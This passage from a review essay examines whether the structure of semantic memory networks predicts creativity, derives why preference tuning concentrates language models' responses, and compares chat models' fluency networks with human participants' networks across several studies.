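Creativity had slight positive correlations with path length and modularity, though the hypothesis predicts negative ones. With 92 people, the margin of error for each correlation is about ±0.2. Any link between creativity and short paths is therefore unlikely to be more than weak, and a weak link with clustering remains possible.

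Several features of the study could have hidden a real relation. Its creativity score counted acceptable uses and gave no extra credit for very original ones. Many of the students were bilingual, and 28 of them did the tasks in their second language. Animals are also a narrow topic compared with 96 cues from 24 categories. Three lists provide limited data for estimating one person's network, and the shared starting probabilities pull everyone's network towards the same shape. However, the creativity score did measure something, since it correlated at 0.31 with the number of animals a student listed, and its correlation with intelligence was about the size that a meta-analysis had found.

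Skurnik and Kenett (2026), in *Semantic Memory Structure and Self-Evaluation of Creativity*, avoided some of these problems by asking people to rate all 190 pairs of twenty words, which requires no recall. In the first study, 236 people proposed solutions to everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about a friend's misconduct at work. Of five network measures, only eigenvector centrality, which is high when words have well-connected neighbours, correlated with originality. The correlation was 0.14, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation between people. In the second study, 106 people solved dilemmas and thought of unusual uses for objects, and no network measure predicted originality in either task.

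These results do not support the abstract's conclusion that ideation fluency and network integration "consistently predicted originality across tasks". Fluency, the number of ideas a person produced, was the more consistent predictor, but it too was weak and did not predict originality for the dilemmas in the second study.

The later studies differ from the 2014 one in sample, task and grouping, so it is unclear which of these explains the weaker results. Splitting people into groups is plausibly part of the explanation, because it discards the differences within each half and leaves only two networks to compare, so chance has a large influence on the result.

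### Flat associations or faster recall

If the shape of the network explains little, creative people must produce rarer words for some other reason. Benedek and Neubauer proposed one in 2013. They compared how the 50 most creative and the 50 least creative of their 150 students responded to six cues, such as "street" and "lion". On average, 70% of students gave the most common response to a cue, and 22% gave the tenth most common. The decline was equally steep in both groups.

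The more creative students, however, wrote 16 words a minute, against 13 for the less creative students. Nearly everyone starts with common words and moves on to rarer ones, so a fast writer reaches the rare words sooner. Adjusting for the number of words removed most of the difference in rarity between the groups. The more creative students were ahead from the first half-minute, although Mednick had predicted they would start slowly.

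This test differed somewhat from the one Mednick imagined. Someone who would say "car" first only a quarter of the time may still write it at some point during a minute, so two groups can look equally steep even if their first responses differ. The measure also covers only the ten most common words. Creative people might have stronger links to rare words, but the strength of a response that only one student gives is hard to estimate.

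Kenett and colleagues replied that a full account of creativity needs both the structure of memory and the control people have over their search. That is reasonable, but it means giving up the simpler claim that the network alone explains the difference. Patel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which creative thinking was more closely related to semantic memory than to memory for personal events. This is evidence that knowledge plays a role in creativity, but not that any particular arrangement of it does.

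### Memory or search

Psychologists disagree about whether the list a person gives when asked to name animals reflects how their memory is organised or how they search it. People tend to name animals in runs, such as several pets followed by several sea creatures, with a pause before each new run. *Towards a path dependent account of category fluency* (Heineman, Koenen and Varma, 2024) reviews two explanations of this pattern.

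Hills, Jones and Todd (2012) compared recall to foraging. An animal feeding on berries does best if it leaves a bush when the rate of finding berries there drops below the average for the whole area. Similarly, a person listing animals names pets until they become hard to recall, then moves to another part of memory. Their model has a local cue, which favours animals similar to the last one named, and a global cue, which favours animals that people often name.

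Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths (2015) showed that the same pattern can arise without any decision to switch. Their model takes a random walk between linked words in a network made from free associations. Related animals have many links to one another, so the walk stays among them for a while and often returns to animals it has already named. The model doesn't name them again, and these silent repeats produce the pauses. Jones, Hills and Todd replied that free associations are themselves the result of a search, so a network made from them may already contain the search process that the model was meant to do without.

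Lists alone may not settle this, because people with identical memories can produce lists that suggest different networks. Suppose everyone's memory holds twenty farm animals and twenty sea animals in two separate clusters, and everyone names twenty animals. In a "persistent" group, half the people name all the farm animals and the other half name all the sea animals. The cosine is then 1 between two farm animals and 0 between a farm animal and a sea animal. In a "switching" group, everyone names ten random animals of each kind, and the cosine is 0.47 between two farm animals and 0.50 between a farm animal and a sea animal. A researcher would find two completely separate clusters in the persistent group and none in the switching group.

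The method Lange and colleagues used has a similar weakness. It assumes that everyone searches by the same random walk, so any difference in how people search shows up as a difference in the estimated networks.

Pauses add information, but Heineman and colleagues found that competing models predict them about equally well. They therefore had each model produce a thousand lists and measured how many words and short sequences these shared with 141 human lists. Human lists scored 0.22. A random walk on free associations scored 0.08, and a version of the foraging model scored 0.12, or 0.18 with an added cue for moving between kinds of animals. The researchers concluded that people search deliberately. However, the better foraging models took the popularity of each animal from the same 141 lists used to score them. When popularity came from Wikipedia instead, the foraging model scored 0.06, below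 the random walk.

Measuring memory and search separately does not fully distinguish their roles either. Ovando-Tellez and colleagues gave 86 people ambiguous words, similar to "bank", and recorded how often their associations switched from one meaning to another. People who switched more had more efficient networks, meaning shorter routes between words, as measured by a separate task in which they rated 595 word pairs. They also did better on tests of word retrieval and, less certainly, on tests of mental control. People who stayed with one meaning for longer had more ideas for unusual uses of objects, but staying longer was unrelated to the network measures.

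*The Role of Knowledge in Creative Thinking* (2024) acknowledges that it is hard to represent how memory is organised, and harder still to model the processes that work on it at the same time.

### Between rigid and chaotic

Even if creative people have shorter paths, the shortest possible paths would not be best. In the 2014 study, random networks with the same numbers of words and edges had an ASPL of 2.7, well below the 3.93 of the more creative group. Judged by path length alone, these random networks would rank as more creative than that group's network, even though their links are meaningless.

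Researchers therefore often place networks on a scale from rigid to chaotic, with creativity somewhere in between. Rastelli and colleagues cite the networks of people with high-functioning autism as an example of the rigid end. Kenett and colleagues associate the chaotic end with the loose associations that can occur in schizophrenia. A creative idea has to be appropriate as well as new, and a memory in which everything leads to everything else would offer many combinations but little help in choosing the appropriate ones.

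Some evidence fits this proposal. According to Rastelli and colleagues, *Structure and flexibility*, by Kenett, Beaty and colleagues, found that more intelligent people had networks with longer paths and higher modularity, while more creative people had networks with lower modularity. People who scored high on both had a network that combined features of each. The more intelligent half of the Italian children also had slightly longer paths, at 2.21 against 2.10. Structure that looks rigid in a creativity study may therefore have advantages.

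Older word association studies reviewed by Benedek and Neubauer also suggest that rarer associations do not always indicate more creativity. In Gough's 1976 study of scientists and students, people whom colleagues and supervisors rated as creative gave more of the responses that 1% to 10% of people give, but not more of the rarest ones. Merten and Fischer (1999) found that writers and actors gave more unusual associations than people with schizophrenia. But when the researchers asked for common words, the writers and actors answered like anyone else, while the people with schizophrenia did not. Creative people may differ from others less in how unusual their associations are than in their ability to restrict them to common ones when a task requires it.

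Nobody has said where on the scale the best point lies, so a researcher can call a short path flexible if the person is creative and chaotic if the person is not. To make the proposal testable, researchers would have to specify a range of values for a given task and set of words before collecting data.

### When the respondent is a model

A language model's sampling procedure partly plays the role that search plays in a person. Heineman and colleagues found that animal lists from Llama 2 Chat, a tuned model, scored 0.04 for similarity to human lists and changed category too often. When they raised the probability of animals that people often name, the score rose to 0.21, almost the human level. They had not retrained the model, so its stored associations were the same, but a network built from the new lists would have looked different.

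Tuning could similarly make a model favour typical animals without changing its knowledge of how animals are related. A researcher could check this by asking the base and tuned versions to list animals and to rate how closely pairs of animals are related. If only the network built from the lists changes, tuning has probably affected how the model selects words. If the ratings change too, tuning may have affected the associations themselves, although it can also change how a model uses a rating scale.

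The rigid-to-chaotic scale also complicates any comparison with a base model. A base model that drifts off topic or picks animals almost at random could have short paths for the same reason a random network does. Tuning might then lengthen the paths by removing noise, which would be an improvement. The share of valid answers and the shuffled baseline help distinguish this removal of noise from a real narrowing.

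People who produce more words and ideas tend to be more creative, and this finding is more consistent than the one linking creativity to network shape. It does not transfer to models, because they do not work under a time limit. The relation between network shape and creativity across people is too weak to infer a model's creativity from its ASPL. If tuning raised a model's ASPL but left its ideas just as original and useful, the ideas would be better evidence of its creativity.

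## Why preference tuning should concentrate a model's responses

In preference tuning, developers reward whole answers, such as a summary or a piece of advice, rather than word associations, so any change in the words a model lists in response to "dog" is a side effect. This kind of training has a known mathematical optimum, which gives some idea of what the side effect should look like.

### The optimum of reward training

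RLHF and DPO look different in practice but have the same goal, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For a given prompt, both try to maximise

average reward − β × KL

Let *p*₀(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives the answer *y*, *p*(*y*) the probability after training, and *r*(*y*) the reward for that answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if training changes nothing and grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The number β sets the weight of the KL penalty.

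Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the KL penalty, the best possible model gives the highest-scoring answer every time, even if the runner-up is almost as good. This would happen even with a perfect measure of human preferences.

With the penalty, the quantity *r*(*y*) − β log(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) must be the same for every answer at the optimum. If it were higher for one answer than for another, moving a little probability to the first would improve the total. Solving for *p*(*y*) gives

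*p*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore multiplies each old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

*Z* disappears when one compares two answers, *a* and *b*:

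*p*(*a*)/*p*(*b*) = *p*₀(*a*)/*p*₀(*b*) × exp((*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))/β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) draw two conclusions from this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. First, answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had before training, so training never helps a rare answer become as likely as an equally good common one. Second, when β is small, tiny differences in reward produce enormous differences in probability. With β at 0.001, a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by more than 10⁴³, so the answer with the lower reward is still possible in theory but never appears in practice.

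The starting model in this formula is normally the model after SFT, not the base model, so the formula doesn't cover the effects of SFT. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can make a model's responses less or more varied than the examples it imitates, depending on the model and the data. Finding where narrowing begins therefore requires experiments on successive training stages.

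Real training may also miss the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained very simple models, in which each token depends only on the previous one, with a reward for valid answers. For a small β, the optimum gives nearly all the probability to valid answers and keeps their relative probabilities the same as before training. But the trained models lost almost all their variety from each of eight random starting points, even though other models of the same kind came closer to the optimum. The formula may therefore understate the narrowing.

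### A taste for the familiar

The effect of all this on variety depends on what earns a high reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long known that people like things more after repeated exposure and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. (The paper's title refers to its remedy, a prompt that asks for several answers with their probabilities.)

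Zhang and colleagues use the starting model's own log-probability as a measure of how typical an answer is. Leaving out a noise term that cancels, the reward is then

*r*(*y*) = *u*(*y*) + α log *p*₀(*y*)

where *u*(*y*) is how useful the answer really is and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the optimum gives

*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*u*(*y*)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training simply raises their old probabilities to a power greater than 1. Jokes and opening lines of stories are often in this position, and so are the animals in a fluency list, since "otter" is as correct as "dog".

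Suppose the starting model's associates for "table" are "chair", "leg", "food" and "wood", with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If α equals β, the power is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum, 0.30, gives new probabilities of 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. Entropy falls from 1.85 to 1.56 bits. Sampling the starting model at a temperature of 0.5 would give the same probabilities. With higher powers, the model comes closer to always answering "chair".

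Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in real ratings of 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset. Raters had judged the two answers in each pair equally correct, but tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful. An advantage of one standard deviation in typicality raised an answer's odds of getting the higher rating by 42% or 47%, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

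This is good evidence that raters prefer predictable text, but weaker evidence of bias, because predictable text may also be clearer. Even answers matched for correctness can differ in clarity, and Zhang and colleagues did not match answers for correctness in the four other datasets. If raters do have the bias, a more accurate reward model won't remove it, because a perfect copy of their preferences would include it.

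The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the estimates of α (0.57 and 0.65) use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The two measures are equal for a one-token answer, where the lower estimate and a typical β of 0.1 would imply a power of 6.7, raising "chair" from 40% to 87%. For a 100-token answer, the same bias corresponds to an α of 0.0057 and a power of only 1.06. The raters were judging whole answers, and nobody knows how strong their bias would be for single words.

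Some preference data, including one of the four datasets, comes from models instead of people. If tuning made models prefer predictable text more strongly, models trained on their judgements would become narrower with each generation. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made models' own writing more predictable but hardly changed how strongly they preferred predictable text as judges.

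### When raters disagree

A model can also become narrow without any bias in its raters. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, start from the way RLHF turns votes into rewards. If a share *s* of raters prefers answer *a* to answer *b*, the usual reward model learns a difference in reward of log(*s*/(1 − *s*)). If the starting model considered the answers equally likely, the optimum is

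*p*(*a*)/*p*(*b*) = (*s*/(1 − *s*))^(1/β)

If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers, the ratio of votes is 4 to 1. At a β of 0.1, training raises this ratio to the tenth power, about a million to one, so the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Even with a 55% majority, it gives the majority's answer 88% of the time. The same applies when the choice is unimportant, such as between two synonyms.

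Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty, which does two jobs at once. The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy, which is high when the model writes things its starting version would have found unlikely, minus the entropy of the model's own answers. The penalty therefore keeps the model close to its starting point and also encourages variety, and β sets the strength of both. Developers choose a low β so that the model can change, and this leaves variety with little weight. The proposed alternative, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy a separate weight, τ:

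average reward + τ × entropy − β × cross-entropy

The optimum is now proportional to *p*₀(*y*)^(β/τ) × exp(*r*(*y*)/τ). Setting τ equal to β gives ordinary preference tuning. When τ is 1, two answers that were equally likely before tuning end up with the same shares as the raters' votes, 80% and 20% in the example.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes. The algebra supports this, since removing the penalty gives the narrowest model and raising its weight, β, brings variety back. Blaming the penalty is therefore somewhat misleading. The stronger part of Slocum and colleagues' argument is that a single setting can't give developers both a large change in behaviour and a varied model.

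They trained one copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO and another with their own objective, using the same human preferences, then drew 16 answers per prompt from each copy on 500 prompts. They compared the trade-off between variety and quality for every pairing of three variety measures with three quality measures. At raised temperatures, their method did better than DPO in all nine pairings. When DPO also used sampling rules that exclude unlikely tokens, their method was still ahead in six. DPO's answers turned into nonsense at temperatures not far above 1, but the new method's didn't, even at extreme settings.

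Variety also helped a related model with difficult math. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts each, the new method beat DPO by 10% and DPO at a higher temperature by 4%. DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where the most likely approach usually works.

The results come from small models of one family, and quality did fall when τ was high. Judging from the formula, one reason may be that a high τ also flattens the starting model's probabilities, including the very low ones that keep nonsense rare. Slocum and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that favouring the majority removes errors when raters disagree by mistake. Raters in one of their datasets disagreed 37% of the time, probably often for this reason. Concentration is a loss when raters disagree out of taste, as they may about a poem, rather than because some misread the question.

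GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead of the penalty. Their method gives rare but good answers a bonus just large enough to make all good answers equally likely at the optimum.

### Sharpening or reordering

In the optimum, the exponent on the old probabilities sharpens them without changing their order, while differences in usefulness can change the order. The third column of the table shows the sharpened distribution from the earlier example. The last column shows the distribution when there is no typicality bias but raters prefer "wood", which gives it an extra reward of 0.2, with β at 0.1.

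| Response to "table" | Before tuning | Sharpened | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| chair | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| leg | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| food | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| wood | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.85 | 1.56 | 1.83 |

"Wood" overtakes "chair" once its extra reward exceeds β × log(0.4/0.1), or 0.14. The least likely response has then become the most likely, but entropy has hardly changed, so a study that measured only entropy would miss the shift.

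With an open model, researchers can plot each response's log probability after tuning against its log probability before. If tuning only sharpens, the responses to a cue lie on a straight line with a slope of 1 + α/β, which is the same for every cue. Sampling at a temperature equal to the slope then restores the old probabilities. Learned preferences scatter the points around the line, and in that case no temperature can restore the old probabilities.

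*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) argues against pure sharpening on similar grounds. If tuning only made models more deterministic, their most likely answers would not change, and tuned models should match people's choices at least as often as base models do.

Some tuned models are so concentrated that raising the temperature does little to vary their responses. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose between options with equal probability. They picked the same option more than 94% of the time, and in some cases it was over a million times as likely as an alternative. A temperature of 2 would still leave a ratio of about 1,000 to 1. Sharpening can't make equal probabilities unequal, so the models must have had some preference before tuning or learned one during it. If the earlier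 preference was 2 to 1, sharpening would have to raise the probabilities to a power of about 20 to reach a million to 1.

Temperature is a less reliable test for lists, because it acts on one token at a time while preference tuning rewards the whole answer. For example, a model asked for two animals might answer "dog, cat" 40% of the time and otherwise say "horse" followed by one of ten equally likely animals, so that each "horse" list has a probability of 6%. If tuning squares the probabilities of whole lists, "dog, cat" gets 0.16 and the ten "horse" lists get 0.036 in total. "Dog" then comes first 82% of the time, although the lists are still ranked in the same order. Sampling each word at a temperature of 2 brings "horse" back to only 32%, not the original 60%. A researcher who looked only at first words would conclude that tuning had taught the model to prefer dogs. One-word associations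 avoid this problem, at least when each word is a single token.

### Why path length could go either way

Steeper responses don't imply longer paths. For example, two models could each give only one response to each of ten animals, which is as steep as possible and makes the entropy zero for every cue. In one model, each animal prompts the next in a circle, so the network is a ring with an ASPL of 2.8. In the other, "dog" prompts "cat" and every other animal prompts "dog", so the network is a star with an ASPL of 1.8.

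Less extreme sharpening could also either lengthen or shorten paths. It weakens rare associations most, and if these are the bridges between groups, such as a link from "horse" to "whale", losing them lengthens paths. But it also removes rare words from the lists, and a smaller vocabulary tends to shorten paths. In a co-occurrence network, the animals that remain in nearly every list can also shorten paths by acting as hubs.

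If tuning changes the order in which a model lists its associations, the effect on an order-based network depends on what raters like. If they prefer tidy answers, the model might list all the pets before the sea creatures, which would separate the two groups in the network. If they prefer answers that cover a topic broadly, it might jump between kinds of animal, which would bring the groups closer together.

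## Fluency networks of chat models compared with people's

The theory does not predict whether tuning will lengthen or shorten the paths in a model's network. Most studies that compare chat models' fluency networks with people's found longer paths and higher modularity in the models.

| Model | Task | Paths compared with people's | Modularity compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several models playing 30 occupations | Animals | Longer | Higher |
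| GPT-4o | Two categories and two cue words | Longer | Higher |
| GPT-5 | Animals, fruits, household objects | Longer, except for animals | Higher |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | Spanish vocabulary | Longer | Higher |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Words beginning with F | Shorter | Not measured |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Several tasks merged | Shorter | Lower |

### Longer paths in GPT-4o

The earliest of these comparisons is *The fluency-based semantic network of LLMs differs from humans* by Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025). They took 30 people's animal lists from an existing database and had several language models list animals while playing people in 30 common occupations, such as chef. According to Domanti and colleagues, the models' networks had longer paths, lower clustering and higher modularity than the people's. Wang and colleagues concluded that "LLMs have poorer creativity and flexibility compared to humans",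 although the study didn't measure creativity.

Domanti and colleagues did measure it, in the same 81 psychology students whom Campidelli and colleagues had tested. Over two days in March 2025, the researchers opened 81 new chats with GPT-4o and gave it the same tasks and instructions as the students, without assigning it a role. Two experts then rated the proposed uses for a shoe and a fork without knowing which came from the model. The researchers split the students at the median originality score and used the word lists to build one network for each half and one for GPT-4o.

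| Measure | GPT-4o | Less original students | More original students |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPL | 4.38 | 3.43 | 3.33 |
| Modularity | 0.692 | 0.666 | 0.662 |
| Clustering | 0.705 | 0.710 | 0.715 |
| Percolation integral | 77.9 | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| Average number of uses | 43.8 | 12.2 | 19.1 |
| Average originality | 1.99 | 1.97 | 2.11 |

GPT-4o looks more rigid than even the less original half of the students on all four network measures, but only the percolation results remain significant after correcting for the number of runs, with t-statistics of 2.8 and 2.7. The difference in path length between the model and those students is about nine times the difference between the two halves of the students. Even so, the corrected t-statistics are only 1.6 and 1.8 for the model's longer paths and 1.0 and 1.2 for its higher modularity, too low to rule out chance.

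The percolation results are also hard to compare because the model's network came from 81 lists and each student network from about 40. Chance produces more high cosines in small samples, and the filter keeps the highest ones. If two unrelated words each appear in a tenth of the lists, their cosine reaches 0.5 about 4% of the time with 40 lists, but only about 0.3% of the time with 80. The students' networks may therefore hold together better partly because they come from fewer lists. Rebuilding the model's network from random sets of 40 lists would show how much of the difference remains.

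Differences in how much the students said may also have shortened the paths in their networks. The students gave between 2 and 36 uses for the objects, while the model gave between 35 and 55. If the word lists varied in the same way, most rare words came from the students who listed the most words. A rare animal and a rare vegetable would then often occur in the same student's answers, and the network could link them even though neither brings the other to mind. Chats with a single model vary less in length, so they would produce fewer such links.

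### A rigid network with average ideas

Domanti and colleagues predicted that GPT-4o would fall between the two halves of the students in both originality and flexibility. Its originality did fall between them, but its network was more rigid than that of either half. This suggests that a model with a rigid network can still produce more original ideas than people whose networks are more flexible.

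The evidence for this is weak, mainly because the researchers split the students by the same originality scores they then compared. Every student in the lower half scored 2.00 or less and every student in the upper half scored at least 2.02, so any model with a roughly average score would probably land between the two averages. GPT-4o scored 1.98, slightly below the average of about 2.04 for all 81 students. Its lead over the lower half's average also depends on a few very low scores, as the median in that half was 2.00, higher than GPT-4o's score. The p-value for that lead was 0.048.

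The ratings were coarse as well. In the lower half, every student's three best ideas averaged exactly 2.00, which suggests that most ideas were rated 2 and that the split mainly separated students with at least one higher-rated idea from students with none. GPT-4o's three best ideas averaged 2.25, but they came from a list of about 44 ideas, which had more chances to include a good one than the less original students' lists of about 12. The more original students still did better than the model, averaging 2.59 from lists of about 19.

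Domanti and colleagues offer several explanations for the mismatch between network and ideas. Settings such as temperature might compensate for a rigid network, but the researchers could not test this because the chat interface hides the settings. The less original students might have been tired or unmotivated. GPT-4o's speed might also let it reach remote associations despite its network, but this is doubtful, since a language model produces unusual and common ideas in the same way, one token at a time.

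A simpler explanation is that the tasks had different instructions. For the shoe and the fork, the instructions were to give original uses, whereas for the word lists they were only to give as many words as possible. A model may name typical animals when nobody asks for unusual ones and still produce unusual uses on request. The uses task is also common in research, so GPT-4o's training data may have included human answers to it.

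The model's originality scores varied less than the students'. Averages for the 81 chats ranged from 1.93 to 2.07, while the students' ranged from 1.57 to 2.44. Some of this difference is expected, because each of the model's averages came from 44 ratings and each of the students' from only 12 or 19, and averages of more ratings vary less. But if single ideas from the model and the students varied equally, the standard deviation of the students' averages would be about 1.7 times the model's, and it was between three and four times as large.

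### How vocabulary affects the comparison

Cınar and colleagues compared GPT-5 with 20 literate and 24 illiterate adults in Ankara. The illiterate adults had been attending literacy classes for an average of about ten months. Everyone had one minute to list words in each category. To hold GPT-5 to the same limit, the researchers used ChatGPT's voice mode and counted only the words it spoke within the minute. In each of 20 sessions, the model played someone with the age and schooling of one of the literate participants. The researchers built one network for each group and category by linking each word to the next one in its list.

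| Category and group | Words per list | ASPL | Clustering | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, illiterate adults | 13.8 | 3.53 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Animals, literate adults | 25.0 | 4.07 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Animals, GPT-5 | 60.0 | 4.05 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Fruits, illiterate adults | 9.9 | 2.84 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Fruits, literate adults | 14.9 | 3.51 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Fruits, GPT-5 | 39.8 | 4.52 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
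| Objects, illiterate adults | 15.3 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Objects, literate adults | 23.6 | 4.76 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Objects, GPT-5 | 49.0 | 5.04 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

The illiterate adults had the shortest paths in all three categories. This suggests that short paths are not a reliable sign of a flexible memory, since otherwise learning to read would make memory more rigid. Cınar and colleagues suggest that reading and schooling spread a person's knowledge over more subcategories and loosen the links between familiar words. They regard GPT-5, which learned from text, as an extreme, "hyper-literate" case of the same process.

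Vocabulary size could explain much of this pattern without any difference in how memory is organised. In a random network of *n* words with *k* neighbours each, the average path length is roughly log *n* / log *k*. If each word has four neighbours, doubling the vocabulary adds half a step to the average path. The literate adults named 1.5 to 1.8 times as many words per list as the illiterate adults, and their paths were about 0.5 to 0.7 steps longer.

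Longer lists also add links, which shorten paths. Twenty lists of 60 animals contain 1,180 pairs of neighbouring words, while twenty lists of 25 contain 480. This may explain why GPT-5's paths for animals were no longer than the literate adults', even though it named more than twice as many animals. Its modularity was higher in every category, but large networks with few links per word tend to have high modularity even when the links are random. Its clustering was higher than the literate adults' for both animals and household objects, although the paper's discussion describes it as the weakest of the three groups.

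The statistical tests provide little evidence either way. Each group had only one network per category, so the researchers had no values for individual participants to compare. Instead, they simulated these values from group averages and standard deviations, and tested those. The results conflict. For the difference in path length between GPT-5 and the literate adults, one analysis gives a p-value of 0.021 and another gives 0.314. For modularity, both give values below 0.001, but when the researchers repeated the simulation with 100 different random seeds, only 6% of the runs showed a significant difference. Even if the results agreed, simulated participants couldn't show whether a new group of real participants would give the same result.

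### Shorter paths in Claude and Qwen

Qiu and colleagues controlled for both list length and vocabulary. Across the 197 shared words, the average shortest path length was lower for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (4.40) than for people (5.32), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Later papers have described this result wrongly. Paris-Colombo and colleagues, for example, cite it as evidence that models' networks are poorly integrated, but Qiu and colleagues describe Claude's network as the more efficient one overall.

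Limiting both networks to the same words shortened the people's lists more than Claude's, so the comparison was still not fully fair. It removed 279 of the people's words that Claude never produced. At most 201 of those were given by only one person, so the 279 words account for at least 357 of the people's 1,790 responses, about a fifth. Only 29 of Claude's words were left out. Shorter lists leave more pairs of words that never occur together, so the human network may have lost edges and gained longer paths.

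The words Claude repeated most may also have shortened its paths by acting as hubs. The most common word among people was "fun", which appeared in 34 of the 106 lists, while "fast" appeared 83 times for OpenAI's o3-mini. Qiu and colleagues fitted curves to the word frequencies in rank order. On these curves, the tenth word is about 13% as common as the first for people, but only about 6% as common for Claude. Claude's lists nevertheless leaned towards common words about as much as people's did. The correlation between a word's frequency in everyday language and its frequency in the lists was 0.55 for people and 0.54 for Claude.

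The two sets of lists differed more in which words occurred together. Across all pairs of words, the people's cosines and Claude's had a correlation of only 0.22. The researchers interpret this as further evidence that Claude organises or retrieves words differently, but they don't report how well two random halves of the human sample agree. With 106 short lists and many rare words, that agreement might also be low. Words beginning with F are also a poor test of Mednick's theory, because people search for them partly by sound and spelling.

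Haim and colleagues compared 518 students from Austria, Italy, Singapore and the United States with personas played by Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small tuned model. They chose this model because two larger ones gave noisier answers in a pilot. In networks that merged several tasks, the average shortest path length was 2.85 for the model and 3.24 for the students, and modularity was 0.46 and 0.51. The model also used far fewer words. In one fluency task, it gave 28 different words and the students gave 145. The researchers did not aim to draw general conclusions about people and AI.

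Vocabulary could therefore explain part of the disagreement between studies. GPT-5 named many more words than people did and mostly had longer paths, while Qwen named far fewer and had shorter ones. The GPT-4o study doesn't fit this explanation, because its networks included only words that at least two members of every group had given, and the model's paths were still longer than people's.

### Roles in place of participants

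Researchers usually try to make repeated chats with one model more like answers from different participants by using role prompts. Paris-Colombo and colleagues used the 30 occupations from Wang and colleagues. They asked the model to describe the characteristics of someone in the occupation, then told it to pretend to be such a person "completely" and keep all its answers consistent with the description.

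An instruction like this can create clusters. If a model lists mostly fish when it plays a fisherman and mostly livestock when it plays a farmer, the network will separate fish from livestock because of the prompts. Real fishermen and farmers may also differ this way, but probably less than a model told to stay in character. Roles could therefore raise modularity and lengthen paths, two of the differences Wang and colleagues reported. Roles can't explain all such findings, because GPT-4o had no role and its network differed from people's in the same direction.

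Demographic roles seem to have the opposite weakness: they change very little. When Qiu and colleagues removed age and education from the prompt but kept the target number of words, GPT-4.1's vocabulary across all its lists rose from 69 to 79 different words, while Claude's fell from 150 to 137. In a pilot, Cınar and colleagues had GPT-5 play the illiterate participants, but they dropped the idea because its answers showed no meaningful difference.

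Giving a model a role also doesn't make it stop when a person would. In the F task, people gave about 17 correct words in a minute. Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Claude each gave about 37 when the prompt included only a participant's age and education, and 40 and 42 respectively when it included no information about the participant. OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 76 with age and education. Most models came close to the human average only when the prompt stated how many words the participant had produced, so the similarity in list length came from the researchers' prompt.

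Cınar and colleagues recommend collecting lists from the same model with and without roles, which would show how much of the network comes from the roles. The comparison should also measure vocabulary and list length, because a role that only makes the answers longer would change the network too.

### Small steps within a list

Paris-Colombo and colleagues measured the lists directly, without building networks. They compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82 people who had listed animals for three minutes. Each model produced a list for each of the 30 occupations at eight temperatures from 0 to 1. The researchers picked the length of each model-generated list at random from the lengths of the people's lists, so that the two sets would be similar in length.

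They then used an embedding model, which turns text into a series of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They measured the average step, which is how much the embedding of the list so far changes when the next animal is added. Moving from "dog" to "shark" should usually produce a larger step than moving from "dog" to "cat". They also measured spread, the average distance of the animals' embeddings from the centre of their list.

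People took larger steps than all three models, and their animals were more spread out. The gap in average step size was largest for Claude, at 0.106 in cosine distance, and smallest for Gemini, at 0.068. GPT-4o had the narrowest spread, 0.058 below people's. The gaps in spread for Claude and Gemini were smaller, at 0.025 and 0.016, but still statistically significant.

A third measure, entropy, was also higher for people, but it is hard to interpret. The researchers labelled each step as above or below its own list's median, then calculated the entropy of the labels. About half the steps in any list are above its median, so the entropy should always be close to one bit. Unless the calculation also accounts for the order of the labels, any differences must come mainly from the adjustment for list length.

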